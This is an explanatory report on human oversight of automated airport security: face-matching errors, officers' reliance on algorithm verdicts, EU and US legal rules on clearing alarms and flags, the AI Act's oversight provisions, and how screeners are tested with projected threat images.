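Officials correct many wrong alerts that delay innocent travellers. In Europe they dismiss at least five in six of the matches that software finds in booking records, and a US officer can resolve a failed face comparison by checking the traveller's identity another way. People are less reliable at catching the error when a machine has accepted the wrong face. A checkpoint officer usually has no power to remove a flag from a watch list or booking record, even if it looks wrong.

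### How a machine compares faces

Software locates the face in a photograph and turns it into a *template*, a list of numbers that describes it. As Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches*, explains, a system usually treats two templates as arrows and measures the angle *θ* between them. For templates *a* and *b*,

similarity = cos *θ* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

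Arrows that point the same way score 1, and the score falls as the angle widens. The system reports a match if the score passes a preset threshold.

At an ordinary US document desk, the machine makes a *one-to-one* comparison between a live photo and the picture on the traveller's ID. In TSA's Touchless ID lanes, the traveller shows no document. According to TSA, the system instead compares the live face with a *gallery* of templates that US Customs and Border Protection prepares from passport or visa photos passengers have already given the government.

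Either method can make two kinds of error. In a *false non-match*, the machine rejects the right person, which is a false alarm. In a *false match*, it accepts somebody else, which is a missed threat and raises no alarm. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches and more false non-matches.

A gallery gives a stranger more chances to match. If *f* is the chance that the templates of two different people match, and the gallery holds *N* people, then

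chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If *f* is one in 100,000, a stranger has that chance of matching a single ID photo, but about a 2 per cent chance of matching someone in a gallery of 2,000, assuming the comparisons are independent. An airport can reduce the risk with a smaller gallery or a stricter threshold.

### Fewer officers looking at faces

TSA first tried Touchless ID at Detroit in March 2021, with members of its PreCheck programme. By January 2026 five airlines offered it at 22 airports, and TSA planned to expand it to 65 that spring, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TSA’s faster PreCheck lane is expanding to more airports*. A TSA spokesman told the newspaper that travellers show their face and "the officer just waves them right into the checkpoint".

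Automated gates opened at Atlanta in August 2025. The local news outlet Community Impact reported that TSA runs them with the company Clear and planned to add gates at Reagan National and Seattle-Tacoma the next month. The gates compare the traveller's face with an identity document and with TSA's flight security records. Travellers can decline the photo in either system and have an officer check their ID instead.

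That manual check, with further proof of identity if needed, is also the fallback when a comparison fails. It is much easier than resolving a bag alarm from an image because the traveller is there to answer questions.

Nearly all failed matches will be false alarms, as nearly all bag alarms are, because real cases are so rare. If one traveller in 100,000 is an impostor, and the machine rejects 95 per cent of impostors and 1 per cent of everyone else, only about one rejection in 1,050 is correct. If the machine had checked all 907 million travellers whom TSA screened in 2025, it would have rejected about nine million genuine travellers.

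Official tests of the US systems were mostly reassuring. ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech* summarises tests by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which found no performance problems for any demographic group with the machines at the document desk. The Touchless ID prototype matched faces well but sometimes failed to detect a face in the photo, with detection accuracy ranging from 88 to 97 per cent. If that range reflects differences between groups of travellers, the group with the lowest detection accuracy would have needed a manual check four times as often as the group with the highest.

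False matches, in which the machine accepts the wrong person, are much harder to count at a working checkpoint because nobody has a reason to recheck a traveller the machine accepted. TSA says it deletes photos within 24 hours of the scheduled departure, which protects privacy but leaves little to examine. During its trials, the agency sent encrypted photos and match results to DHS researchers, who could keep them for up to 180 days. Studying a sample like that is probably the only practical way to measure how often false matches occur.

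### What the machine's verdict does to the person checking it

When an officer does look at the face, the face-matching system has often already produced a result. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how seeing such a result first affects people's judgement. They recruited 376 paid members of the public in Maryland and excluded 33 who got easy pairs of celebrity faces wrong. The rest judged 12 pairs of unfamiliar faces on paper, with no time limit. Half the pairs showed the same person and half showed two different people. The researchers had used a commercial algorithm to pick difficult pairs.

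One group saw only the faces. The other two also saw a label on each pair, "same person" on green or "different people" on orange. The researchers told one of these groups that the labels came from a computer and the other that they came from a human. Each labelled survey had two versions, so that every pair appeared with both labels. Volunteers rated each pair from −3 (absolutely certain these are different people) to 3 (absolutely certain this is the same person). In the table, any rating of 1 or more counts as accepting the match.

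| Label on the pair | Different people wrongly accepted | Same person correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels shifted the volunteers' criterion for a match in both directions. With a "same person" label, they needed less resemblance to accept a match. The labels did not make them more or less accurate overall. Sensitivity (*d′*) was about the same with either label, so the volunteers had not stopped looking at the faces, as an earlier study had suggested.

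The shift in ratings was real but modest, averaging 0.39 of a point between the two labels. A label could move someone a full step only in the middle of the scale, from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched, although the paper's abstract describes the effect in general as a full step. The clearest comparison is between the two labels, 25 per cent against 17. The difference between 25 per cent and the 19 per cent for people without labels is less certain, because those people were different volunteers and the margins of error overlap.

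It made no difference whether people thought the label came from a computer or a human, yet 18 per cent of those asked said they did not trust other people to identify someone, compared with only 8 per cent who said this of computers. As with officers and bag alarms, people's stated trust was a poor predictor of how they used the advice.

When software makes a false match, the officer sees the equivalent of the experiment's "same person" label. Participants shown that label missed a quarter of the mismatches. Real officers may do better, since they have training and can see the traveller in person. But the labels in the experiment were right only half the time, and an officer who has seen a machine give thousands of correct results has much more reason to follow it. False matches may also be unusually hard to spot because, as Howard and colleagues point out, the same features can cause errors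 by both people and software.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, gave people the verdicts of a simulated face recognition system. The verdicts improved their performance, but they still did worse than the system alone. In one test, the system made mistakes only on the easiest pairs of faces, which people judged with over 89 per cent accuracy. Participants often failed to correct even these mistakes, and they overruled many correct verdicts.

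People also relied more on the algorithm when masks covered part of the face, according to *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same laboratory as the 2020 experiment. This fits the evidence on X-ray images, where officers give the most weight to a machine's track record when they cannot make out the object.

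These findings don't justify going back to officers alone. Impostors are rare, so an officer working without a machine would face the prevalence effect, and in Mueller's study automated face recognition helped people with rare mismatches. It might be better for the officer to judge the face before seeing the machine's result, with a further check if the two disagree. Howard and colleagues note that combining independent judgements has improved accuracy in forensic work. However, an officer at a document desk has only seconds for each comparison, whereas forensic examiners may have months.

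Howard and colleagues also expect officers to make the opposite mistake. Most failed matches have an innocent explanation, so officers may get into the habit of finding one and letting the traveller through. This would be the cry-wolf effect at the document desk. Requiring a second proof of identity after every failed match would guard against it, but would briefly delay many genuine travellers.

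### When the alert comes from a list or a booking

Other alerts arise before the traveller reaches the airport. In the United States, airlines send TSA each passenger's full name, date of birth and gender, and the Secure Flight system compares these with government watch lists. Depending on the result, the airline may issue an ordinary boarding pass, must mark the passenger for extra screening, or may not issue a pass. The machine at the document desk then shows the officer the passenger's status, and a marked passenger goes to secondary screening even if no scanner has raised an alarm.

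European governments also analyse *passenger name records*, which are an airline's booking details, such as the itinerary, contact information, payment method and baggage. Under an EU directive, airlines send these records to a passenger information unit in each country. The unit's software compares them with databases of wanted people and objects, and with *pre-determined criteria*, which are rules describing features of a trip that officials associate with terrorism or serious crime. An official reviews each match and decides whether to pass it to the police or another authority, which may then question or search the traveller.

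Name matches and rule matches can be wrong in different ways. A date of birth or passport number will normally distinguish two people who share a name, so the reviewer can be nearly certain whether the match is right. A rule match may be accurate about the booking and still flag an innocent person whose trip happens to fit the rule. No document can disprove that kind of match, so the reviewer has to decide whether there are real grounds for suspicion.

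Rule matches can also be mostly wrong because threats are rare. If one passenger in 10,000 is involved in serious crime, and a rule flags half of those people and one in 1,000 of everyone else, about one match in 21 is right.

### The European court's conditions

In June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set limits on this system in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19). Belgium's Constitutional Court had asked whether the directive was compatible with the rights to privacy and data protection. The CJEU called the interference with those rights serious but upheld the directive, provided that governments interpret it narrowly. For example, they may not collect the records of every flight within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

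The CJEU relied on European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019. When officials reviewed the people the software had matched, they found that at least five in six were wrong matches. The judges concluded that the system's suitability depended essentially on this human review working properly.

The reviewers' compliance, in the sense used earlier for bags, was at most about 17 per cent, so they clearly do not approve whatever the software gives them. But this figure comes from their own decisions, so it does not measure their accuracy. They may have passed on some innocent people and cleared some who were not innocent. They do not review passengers whom the software never matched, and the judges acknowledged that the system could also miss people.

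The ruling requires each country to give its reviewers clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must also check for discrimination, including rules that sound neutral but put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. They may not pass on a match without reasonable suspicion, and the unit must document the review. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result. According to a 2023 commentary in Verfassungsblog, the review is meant to spare passengers discriminatory results and false suspicion.

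The judges also excluded self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. They said the directive requires criteria that people have fixed in advance. They added that if nobody can understand why a program picked someone out, a reviewer cannot check the match properly and the traveller cannot effectively challenge it in court.

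It is less clear whether a government could use a model that engineers train once and then freeze. Such a model does not change its own criteria, so it may satisfy the first requirement. But a frozen neural network can be as hard to explain as one that keeps learning, so the judges' second objection would still apply.

### Getting a wrong flag removed

The checkpoint officer rarely knows why a traveller has been flagged. The evidence belongs to another agency and may be secret. Even a thorough search doesn't show whether the alert was right, only that the traveller is carrying nothing dangerous that day. The officer can let the traveller continue to the gate, but the same record may lead to another search on the next trip.

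Letting officers cancel flags would carry the same risk of bias as letting them waive body-scanner alarms, and they would be deciding without the evidence. But when the decision is made away from the checkpoint, the officer who meets the traveller cannot correct a flag, even if they can see at once that it is absurd. If a simple booking mistake caused the flag, such as a wrong date of birth, the airline may be able to correct the details and have them checked again. Otherwise the traveller has to apply elsewhere to have the flag corrected.

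In the United States, travellers can report wrong alerts through the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. They submit their identity details and describe what happened, and DHS checks its records with the other agencies involved. It may then issue a redress number, which the traveller enters in future bookings so that Secure Flight can distinguish them from someone with a similar name. This works well for mistaken identity, but it does not help someone whose own name is on the watchlist for a bad reason unless officials remove the name. It also does not exempt anyone from random searches.

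DHS generally does not tell applicants whether they were on a watch list. Since 2015, however, US citizens and permanent residents who are barred from flying have been able to find out whether they are on the no-fly list, and they may receive a summary of the reasons.

In the EU, a traveller can go to court to challenge a decision based on a booking record. The CJEU held that the authorities must enable the traveller to understand how the criteria and the software work, though they need not reveal the criteria themselves before the case goes to court. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and the traveller must be able to do the same unless state security is at stake. The information unit's data protection officer and the national supervisory authority must also check that the processing is lawful, so correction does not depend entirely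 on travellers' complaints.

Many travellers won't know there is anything to complain about, because an extra search after a booking-record match may look just like a random one.

Even a traveller who knows about a flag may need years to find its cause. Police handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford, at San Francisco airport in January 2005. In 2014, a federal judge found in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* that an FBI agent had put her on the no-fly list in 2004 by ticking the wrong boxes on a form. The computer had matched her name correctly, and the airport staff could see nothing to show that the entry itself was a mistake.

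## What does the law require of the person who reviews an alarm?

European law requires officers to resolve every checkpoint alarm, and on newer cabin-bag scanners they may no longer clear an explosives alarm just by looking at the image. US law requires travellers to go through screening, but the instructions for how officers must handle an alarm are largely secret.

### Who may clear an alarm in Europe

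The main text is the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2015/1998. As adopted in 2015, it set one standard for all machine alarms on cabin bags. Officers had to resolve them "to the satisfaction of the screener", so as to reasonably ensure that nothing prohibited got through. The Commission split that standard in its 2023 amendment. The table shows the resulting standards and the rules for alarms on people.

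| Source of the alarm | What the officer must do |
|---|---|
| Explosives detection system, cabin bag | Screen the bag again with an additional method |
| The same system, installed before July 2023 and used without APIDS | Be satisfied that the bag is safe, and use an additional method if the object's identity is unclear |
| APIDS | Be satisfied that the bag is safe |
| Metal detector or body scanner | Resolve the cause |

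"Satisfaction" is a loose standard. The officer's conclusion must be reasonable but need not be certain, and the published text doesn't specify what evidence is enough. The exception for older machines is stricter because the officer must know what the object is, as in the instruction suggested earlier for on-screen alarm resolution. On newer machines, even a confident identification is not enough.

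The Commission justified the 2023 changes only in general terms, citing changes in the threat and in technology. Requiring a second check is consistent with the experiments in which officers dismissed many true alarms, but the regulation doesn't cite those experiments.

An officer needs much less justification to stop a bag than to clear one. Clearing a bag sometimes requires more than the officer's confidence, but doubt is always enough to stop it. If the officer cannot determine whether a bag contains a prohibited article, the airport must reject it or screen it again, whether or not a machine has raised an alarm. The same applies to a traveller. If a dense object blocks the view, the officer must have the object taken out and screen it separately.

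For hold baggage, the published rules contain the same provision on doubt but don't explain how to resolve a machine's alarm. More detailed instructions, including those for hand searches, are in the same unpublished decision as the APIDS standards. The parent law, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008), generally requires the Commission to publish measures that directly affect passengers, but treats measures as classified if they contain sensitive security information. A traveller can therefore find out that an officer has to resolve an alarm, but not what a proper search involves.

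The parent law lets national governments add stricter requirements based on a risk assessment, provided these are relevant, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. A country could therefore order a search after every alarm, including those on older machines. It has much less freedom to relax the rules, and can do so mainly where flights are few or aircraft are small.

### Time limits and tests for the officer

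Officers should normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes without a break, according to the consolidated regulation from the European Commission (2023). They must then spend at least ten minutes away from the images. The limit applies to cabin and hold baggage, but only when the flow of images is uninterrupted. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), an amendment adopted in February, did not change this limit.

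In the hour-long experiment described earlier, breaks made officers more comfortable but no better at detecting threats. Under alarm-only viewing, the limit would not apply to an officer who sees ten flagged images an hour, because the flow of images is not uninterrupted. It could still apply if the airport sent that officer images from many lanes.

The law also controls who may do the job. Since January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required new officers to pass a practical test and either a theory test or an interview before certification. Officers who operate X-ray or explosives detection equipment must also pass a standardised image test at initial certification and at each recertification. An officer who does not complete recertification within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, loses the right to do the work.

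The image test must cover every relevant category of prohibited article, with images of varying difficulty. The published text does not require the images to include machine alarms. An officer could therefore be good at finding knives and bombs in images without alarms, yet not have shown that they can tell a true alarm from a false one.

### The right to refuse a body scan

European travellers may refuse a body scanner. Before the scan, the airport must tell them about the technology, the conditions of its use and their right to opt out. Anyone who refuses gets another form of screening that includes at least a hand search, whereas a scan may not lead to a search. Most travellers who refuse would therefore be choosing a more intrusive check, but someone whose prosthesis sets off the scanner on every trip loses little by refusing.

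Where officers still interpret the scans, the regulation protects travellers by requiring the officer to sit in a separate place where they cannot see the traveller, and by letting the traveller choose the officer's gender. The machine must also obscure the face and delete the image once the traveller is cleared. Scanners with automatic detection may not store images or link them to a person's identity either.

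The officer must resolve the cause of an alarm but has some choice of method. An officer who considers a hand search of part of the body "inefficient and/or undesirable" may instead combine a test for explosive traces with a hand-held metal detector. The regulation gives no examples, but a turban or a bandaged limb seems to fit. This combination resembles TSA's check for headwear and lets the officer be gentler while still resolving the alarm.

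### How the EU's AI Act reaches a scanner

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an independent assessment. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws in two sections, with Regulation 300/2008 on aviation security in section B.

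Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products in section B. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept this arrangement. The only provisions that apply outright to these products are the article that classifies them as high-risk, a new Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112. Three articles on supervised trials of new systems may also apply in some cases. Article 14, on human oversight, therefore doesn't apply directly to these products.

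Article 14 applies to airports only indirectly. Article 102 of the Act added a sentence to Regulation 300/2008, which appears in the version dated 2 August 2026. Under that sentence, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts detailed rules on the specifications, approval and use of security equipment that contains AI. The duty therefore falls on the Commission, and an airport or manufacturer has to follow Article 14's requirements only as far as the Commission includes them in those rules.

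"Taken into account" is weaker than "complied with", so the Commission must consider human oversight but could decide that an airport needs a different arrangement. The sentence also doesn't change existing standards. The two APIDS products on ECAC's July 2026 list met a standard that the Commission created in 2023, and the February 2026 amendment also came before the sentence applied.

The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The omnibus delayed the high-risk duties for products in Annex I by a year, to August 2028. The delay matters little for airport scanners, because most of those duties would never have applied to them directly.

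The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, so not every alarm comes from AI in the legal sense. A neural network trained to recognise knives clearly meets this definition, but software that only compares density and atomic number with ranges fixed by engineers may not. Some software used on travellers is not security equipment. Certain systems used by police and border authorities fall under a separate list of high-risk uses, to which the Act's duties will apply directly from December 2027. The biometric part of that list generally excludes software that only confirms that a traveller is the person on their passport.

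### Could a checkpoint officer meet Article 14?

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output in a particular case
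- stop the system.

An officer could meet some of these conditions more easily than others. Stopping the system is simple, since a supervisor can close a lane. Understanding it is harder. When Staufer and colleagues tested officers, even detailed information did not help them explain the software's suggestions. Officers also have only seconds per image to consider the software's limits.

The warning about relying too much on the system covers only one kind of error, because officers also dismiss true alarms. Training that only encouraged them to question the machine could make them dismiss more true alarms. To follow the purpose of Article 14, an airport would have to train officers to avoid both errors.

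Interpreting the output is easier with a frame on a CT image than with a box on a body scanner's generic outline.

The power to reverse an output is compatible with the European rule that an officer may not clear an explosives alarm from the image, if the second check at the search table counts as part of the oversight. The officer there can reverse the alarm, with better evidence than an image provides. Alarm-only viewing is harder to reconcile with Article 14, because an officer cannot reverse the result when the machine passes a bag without showing its image. The Commission could still regard that as proportionate if the software missed very little.

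European law gives more authority to the person who reviews airline booking records than to the officer who reviews a screening alarm. For booking records, the 2022 court ruling requires authorities to prefer the reviewer's result to the software's. The difference is defensible because an officer can open a bag to see what is in it, while a reviewer of booking records must decide whether there are grounds to suspect a person.

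Even if the Commission copied Article 14 in full, it would leave out a requirement in Article 26 of the Act. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It is not in the section of the Act that Regulation 300/2008 refers to, so the Commission has to consider whether a scanner's design allows oversight, but not whether an airport gives its officers the authority and time to exercise it.

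### A duty to submit, under secret procedures

US regulations require everyone to submit to screening before entering the secure area of an airport or boarding an aircraft. In *United States v. Aukai* (2007), the federal appeals court for the western states held that once a traveller has walked through the metal detector or put a bag on the belt, officers may finish the search even if the traveller now wants to leave. The judges reasoned that otherwise an attacker could leave whenever officers became suspicious and try again another day.

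Officers have a duty to finish the search, but they must go no further than necessary to find weapons or explosives. It would therefore be hard to use that duty to justify a strip search like the one alleged in the Erway case when a pat-down would have been enough.

TSA's standard operating procedures set out how officers resolve each kind of alarm. The agency treats these procedures as *sensitive security information*, a legal category that lets it withhold material whose release would harm transport security. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full description of the checks could help an attacker. But it also means that a traveller who objects to a search usually cannot tell whether the officer followed the rules.

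### Body scanners in court

A lawsuit gave the public its first formal chance to comment on US body scanners. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties organisation, argued that TSA had made scanners a primary screening method without first asking for public comments. In *EPIC v. DHS* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed and ordered TSA to hold the consultation "promptly", but let it keep using the scanners in the meantime. The court also rejected EPIC's argument that the scans were unreasonable searches under the Fourth Amendment, partly because travellers could choose a pat-down instead.

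TSA published a proposed rule in March 2013 and a final one in March 2016, almost five years after the judgment. The proposed rule defined the scanners as technology that detects "concealed anomalies" without physical contact. Commenters found this too broad, so in the final rule TSA adopted a narrower definition from Congress and required the scanners to use automatic detection software. But the rule regulates the machines, not the officers. In the explanatory text, TSA writes that a pat-down of the marked area "usually" follows an alarm, without stating when an officer may do something else.

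The final rule also left it uncertain whether passengers can refuse a scan. In 2011 the court had noted that no passenger ever had to go through a scanner. In 2016, TSA said that passengers could generally decline, but that it might require a scan "as warranted by security considerations". The agency deliberately left the pat-down option out of the rule. American travellers therefore have an option that TSA can withdraw, rather than the legal right to refuse that European travellers have.

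EPIC filed a petition challenging the rule on 2 May 2016, the day the rule took effect. It argued that TSA had gone back on what the agency told the court, had not shown that the scanners work, and had not properly compared them with alternatives. The first argument is persuasive because the option to refuse had helped make the scanners acceptable in 2011, so reserving the power to remove it was a substantial change. The rule is still in force.

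The dispute about effectiveness is harder to settle from the public record. TSA put the cost of the scanners at about $2.1 billion from 2008 to 2017. It calculated that they would pay for themselves if they prevented one attack roughly every 5 to 23 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. The calculation doesn't estimate how many attacks the scanners actually prevent. It also counted only the direct costs of an attack, so the scanners may need to prevent fewer attacks than this to break even.

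### White House rules on "high-impact" AI

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Under the memo, AI is *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also ensure suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and were to stop using systems that did not, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

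Whether an airport alarm meets the definition may depend on what the officer can do with it. If every bag that triggers an alarm is searched, the alarm is clearly the principal basis for the search. If an officer judges the image first, TSA could argue that the officer's judgement is the principal basis. TSA could make the same argument when a failed face comparison leads only to a manual identity check. The stricter duties might therefore not apply to a system because an officer reviews its output, even if the officer nearly always follows it.

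DHS publishes an inventory of its AI uses, which has included TSA's face comparison at the document desk and in the Touchless ID lanes. Agencies must identify the high-impact uses in these inventories. The label matters to travellers mainly because it triggers the duties on testing, oversight and appeal. TSA's secret procedures, not the label, determine whether an officer may clear a particular alarm.

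Unlike Article 14, the memorandum binds the agency that uses the system, including in how it trains its staff. But a later administration can replace it, and such memoranda do not normally give individuals a right to sue.

### Suing over an officer's conduct

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government over wrongs committed by its employees. It excludes most intentional wrongs, such as battery and false imprisonment, unless the employee is an "investigative or law enforcement officer". The Act defines such an officer as one with legal power to execute searches, seize evidence or make arrests for violations of federal law. TSA officers search people but cannot arrest them, so courts had to decide whether conducting searches was enough to meet the definition.

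In 2006, officers at Philadelphia airport picked Nadine Pellegrino for additional screening. She objected to how they handled her belongings, and they accused her of hitting them with her bags, which she denied. Police arrested her, but the criminal case ended without a conviction. She and her husband then sued.

In *Pellegrino v. TSA* (2019), the full federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled by nine votes to four that the lawsuit could go ahead. The majority relied on the word "or" in the definition, reading it to cover an officer who has the power to search but not to arrest. The dissenters thought Congress had meant officers who investigate crimes, not those who routinely check everyone who flies. The majority's reading is closer to the words of the Act, and a pat-down is a search in any ordinary sense.

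Other appeals courts followed, including the Eighth Circuit in 2020 and the Fourth and Ninth in 2023. In the Eighth Circuit case, *Iverson v. United States*, a man who normally used crutches said he fell because an officer pulled him forward during a pat-down and then let go.

These rulings allow a case to begin, but the traveller still has to prove that the officer did something wrong. They do not make officers personally liable. In *Vanderklok v. United States* (2017), the same court that later decided *Pellegrino* refused to let a traveller sue a TSA employee personally for damages over alleged retaliation against free speech. The rulings also do not create a right to have a false alarm dismissed. An officer who properly pats down a traveller after an alarm has probably committed no wrong, even if the scanner flags that traveller every time.

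### How much discretion is left?

The two systems restrict officers at different points.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives alarm on a cabin bag | Newer machines require a second check. On some older ones, officers may clear objects they can identify | Procedures are secret, but TSA has said officers can clear bags from CT images |
| Body-scanner alarm | Officers must resolve the cause, and may replace a hand search with a trace test and metal detector on part of the body | Officers usually pat down the marked area, with exceptions for some travellers |
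| Traveller refuses the scan | Officers must accept this and search by hand | Officers generally accept this, but TSA may require the scan |

American officers appear to have more discretion at the X-ray screen than European officers, and the difference should grow as European airports replace machines installed before July 2023. For alarms on a person, the European regulation explicitly lets the officer choose a gentler method, whereas in the United States TSA decides which travellers qualify for one.

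## How is it checked that officers and machines catch real threats?

Laboratories test scanners before airports may use them, software tests officers by adding stored images of weapons to scans of real bags, and undercover testers try to get prohibited items through working checkpoints. All three check for missed threats. But since the San Francisco trial of the 1990s, no airport or government appears to have published how often officers clear alarms and how often they are wrong to do so.

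### What a laboratory can measure

In a certification test, the testers know what is in every bag, so they can count hits and false alarms exactly. They can also repeat the test until chance has little effect on the results. If a scanner flags 270 of 300 bags that contain explosives, its long-run hit rate on bags like those is probably between 86 and 93 per cent.

Passengers' bags may differ from the bags used in the certification test, which is why the hold-baggage scanner in San Francisco raised more false alarms than it had in the laboratory. The test also doesn't include the officer who reviews the alarms. Where officers are allowed to clear an alarm by looking at the image, they may clear one raised by a real bomb, so the machine's certified hit rate is only an upper limit on the share of bombs that its alarms will stop.

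### Projected threats

Airports test officers at work mainly through *threat image projection*. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item into the image of a passenger's bag. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the officer examines the bag's image again without the projected item. If not, a colleague searches the bag. An officer who doesn't react to a projection in time gets a message that they missed it.

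Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, put the usual frequency of projected threat images at 1 to 4 per cent of bags. Together with covert tests, these images should weaken the prevalence effect. They also give officers feedback that real screening almost never provides.

The results can affect an officer's job. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), European rules require officers who fall below a minimum hit rate to take remedial training and pass an image test before they screen again. Some airports also reward or penalise officers for their scores.

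### Does a projected bomb set off the alarm?

The scanners at the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied had no automated explosives detection, so officers had no alarms to overrule. Their scores therefore measured only how well they searched without help.

On a scanner with detection software, what projection tests depends on how engineers designed the projection system. The software analyses the real bag, which does not contain the projected bomb. Unless the system also draws an alarm frame around the projected bomb, officers will see only projected bombs that the machine seems to have missed. Projection would then test whether officers rely too much on the machine, but not whether they wrongly dismiss true alarms. There appears to be no published research on how many airports use systems that add the frames.

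Projecting only unframed bombs could also mislead officers. Suppose a lane screens 200 bags an hour, with projected bombs in 3 per cent of them and false alarms on 5 per cent. Each hour, its officers would see six bombs without frames and about ten frames around harmless items. After a few weeks, they would have good reason to think that a frame is no sign of a threat. An airport could avoid this by framing the same share of projected bombs as its machine flags in tests.

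### How realistic are the images?

If projected items look artificial, officers can score well by spotting the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The officers judged that 24 per cent had visible flaws, such as an item that seemed to pass through a solid object, and that 26 per cent showed an implausible situation, such as a weapon placed where anyone would notice it. They judged that 34 per cent had at least one of these problems.

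Most of the problems came from trays of loose belongings. When the software projected a threat onto a tray, 65 per cent of the images had a problem, compared with 8 per cent for bags. (Trays made up 58 per cent of the images, which would imply an overall figure of about 41 per cent. The researchers included extra images that officers had missed and then corrected for this, which may explain the difference.) An airport could make its test much more realistic by projecting fewer threats onto trays.

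Officers who screen hold baggage never see the real bags, so their systems can avoid the problem by showing a stored image of a whole bag with the threat already inside. Experts can inspect these images beforehand and discard the bad ones.

### How many images make a fair score?

Officers get different images, and some are much harder than others. An officer's score therefore depends partly on luck. Psychologists measure the role of luck with *reliability*, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

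reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

A value of 1 means that luck plays no part, and 0 means that the scores are pure luck. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Buser and colleagues checked this formula against about 1.2 million projected images seen by 728 officers between 2015 and 2019, and it fitted well. They then calculated how many images each officer needed in a half-year.

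| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups of officers. For decisions that affect an individual officer, such as compulsory training, the researchers recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. In the last half-year, 82 per cent of the officers had seen too few images to reach 0.8, and none had seen enough to reach 0.9.

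More images were needed because the average hit rate rose to around 90 per cent, which left little difference between the scores of good and very good officers. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had improved or had come to recognise the stored images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90 per cent.

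A minimum score raises a slightly different problem, which is how far luck can move one person's result. Suppose the pass mark is 75 per cent and an officer's true hit rate is 80 per cent. With 100 projected images, that officer would fail about 9 per cent of the time through bad luck. With 345, the average number per half-year at this airport, the risk falls to about 1 per cent.

Even a precise hit rate can mislead, because an officer can raise it by stopping more bags. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) studied 333 cabin-bag officers in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. When there was no projection, some officers almost never reported a threat, while one did so for 19 per cent of bags. Suppose one officer finds 90 per cent of projected threats and stops 19 per cent of harmless bags, while another finds 80 per cent and stops 5 per cent. The second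 has a lower hit rate but is better at telling threats from harmless items, with a *d′* of about 2.5 compared with 2.2.

Cabin-bag systems cannot make this correction properly. As Hofer and Schwaninger point out, they record finding a real gun and mistakenly stopping a harmless bag in the same way. They also do not record each harmless bag that an officer correctly clears. Buser and colleagues had the same problem twenty years later, because their airport's system gave them only total counts of stopped bags, including many that officers had rightly stopped for breaking the rules on liquids or electronics. The hold-baggage system in the 2005 study, however, could count false alarms directly because half of its stored bags were harmless.

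### From projected threats to real objects

In a covert test, someone takes a prohibited item to a checkpoint without the officers' knowledge. Buser and colleagues compared projection scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests of cabin bags at the same airport. Officers found the item in 79 per cent of the tests. Officers whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had about 46 per cent higher odds of finding it, which is the difference between finding 79 per cent of the items and about 85 per cent. An earlier study by Mitroff and others found a moderate link between projection scores and covert test results in one set of data and none in another.

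Projection scores help to show which officers are better, but they do not measure what share of real threats officers would find. Officers did worse in the covert tests than on projected images, probably because the real items were harder to see.

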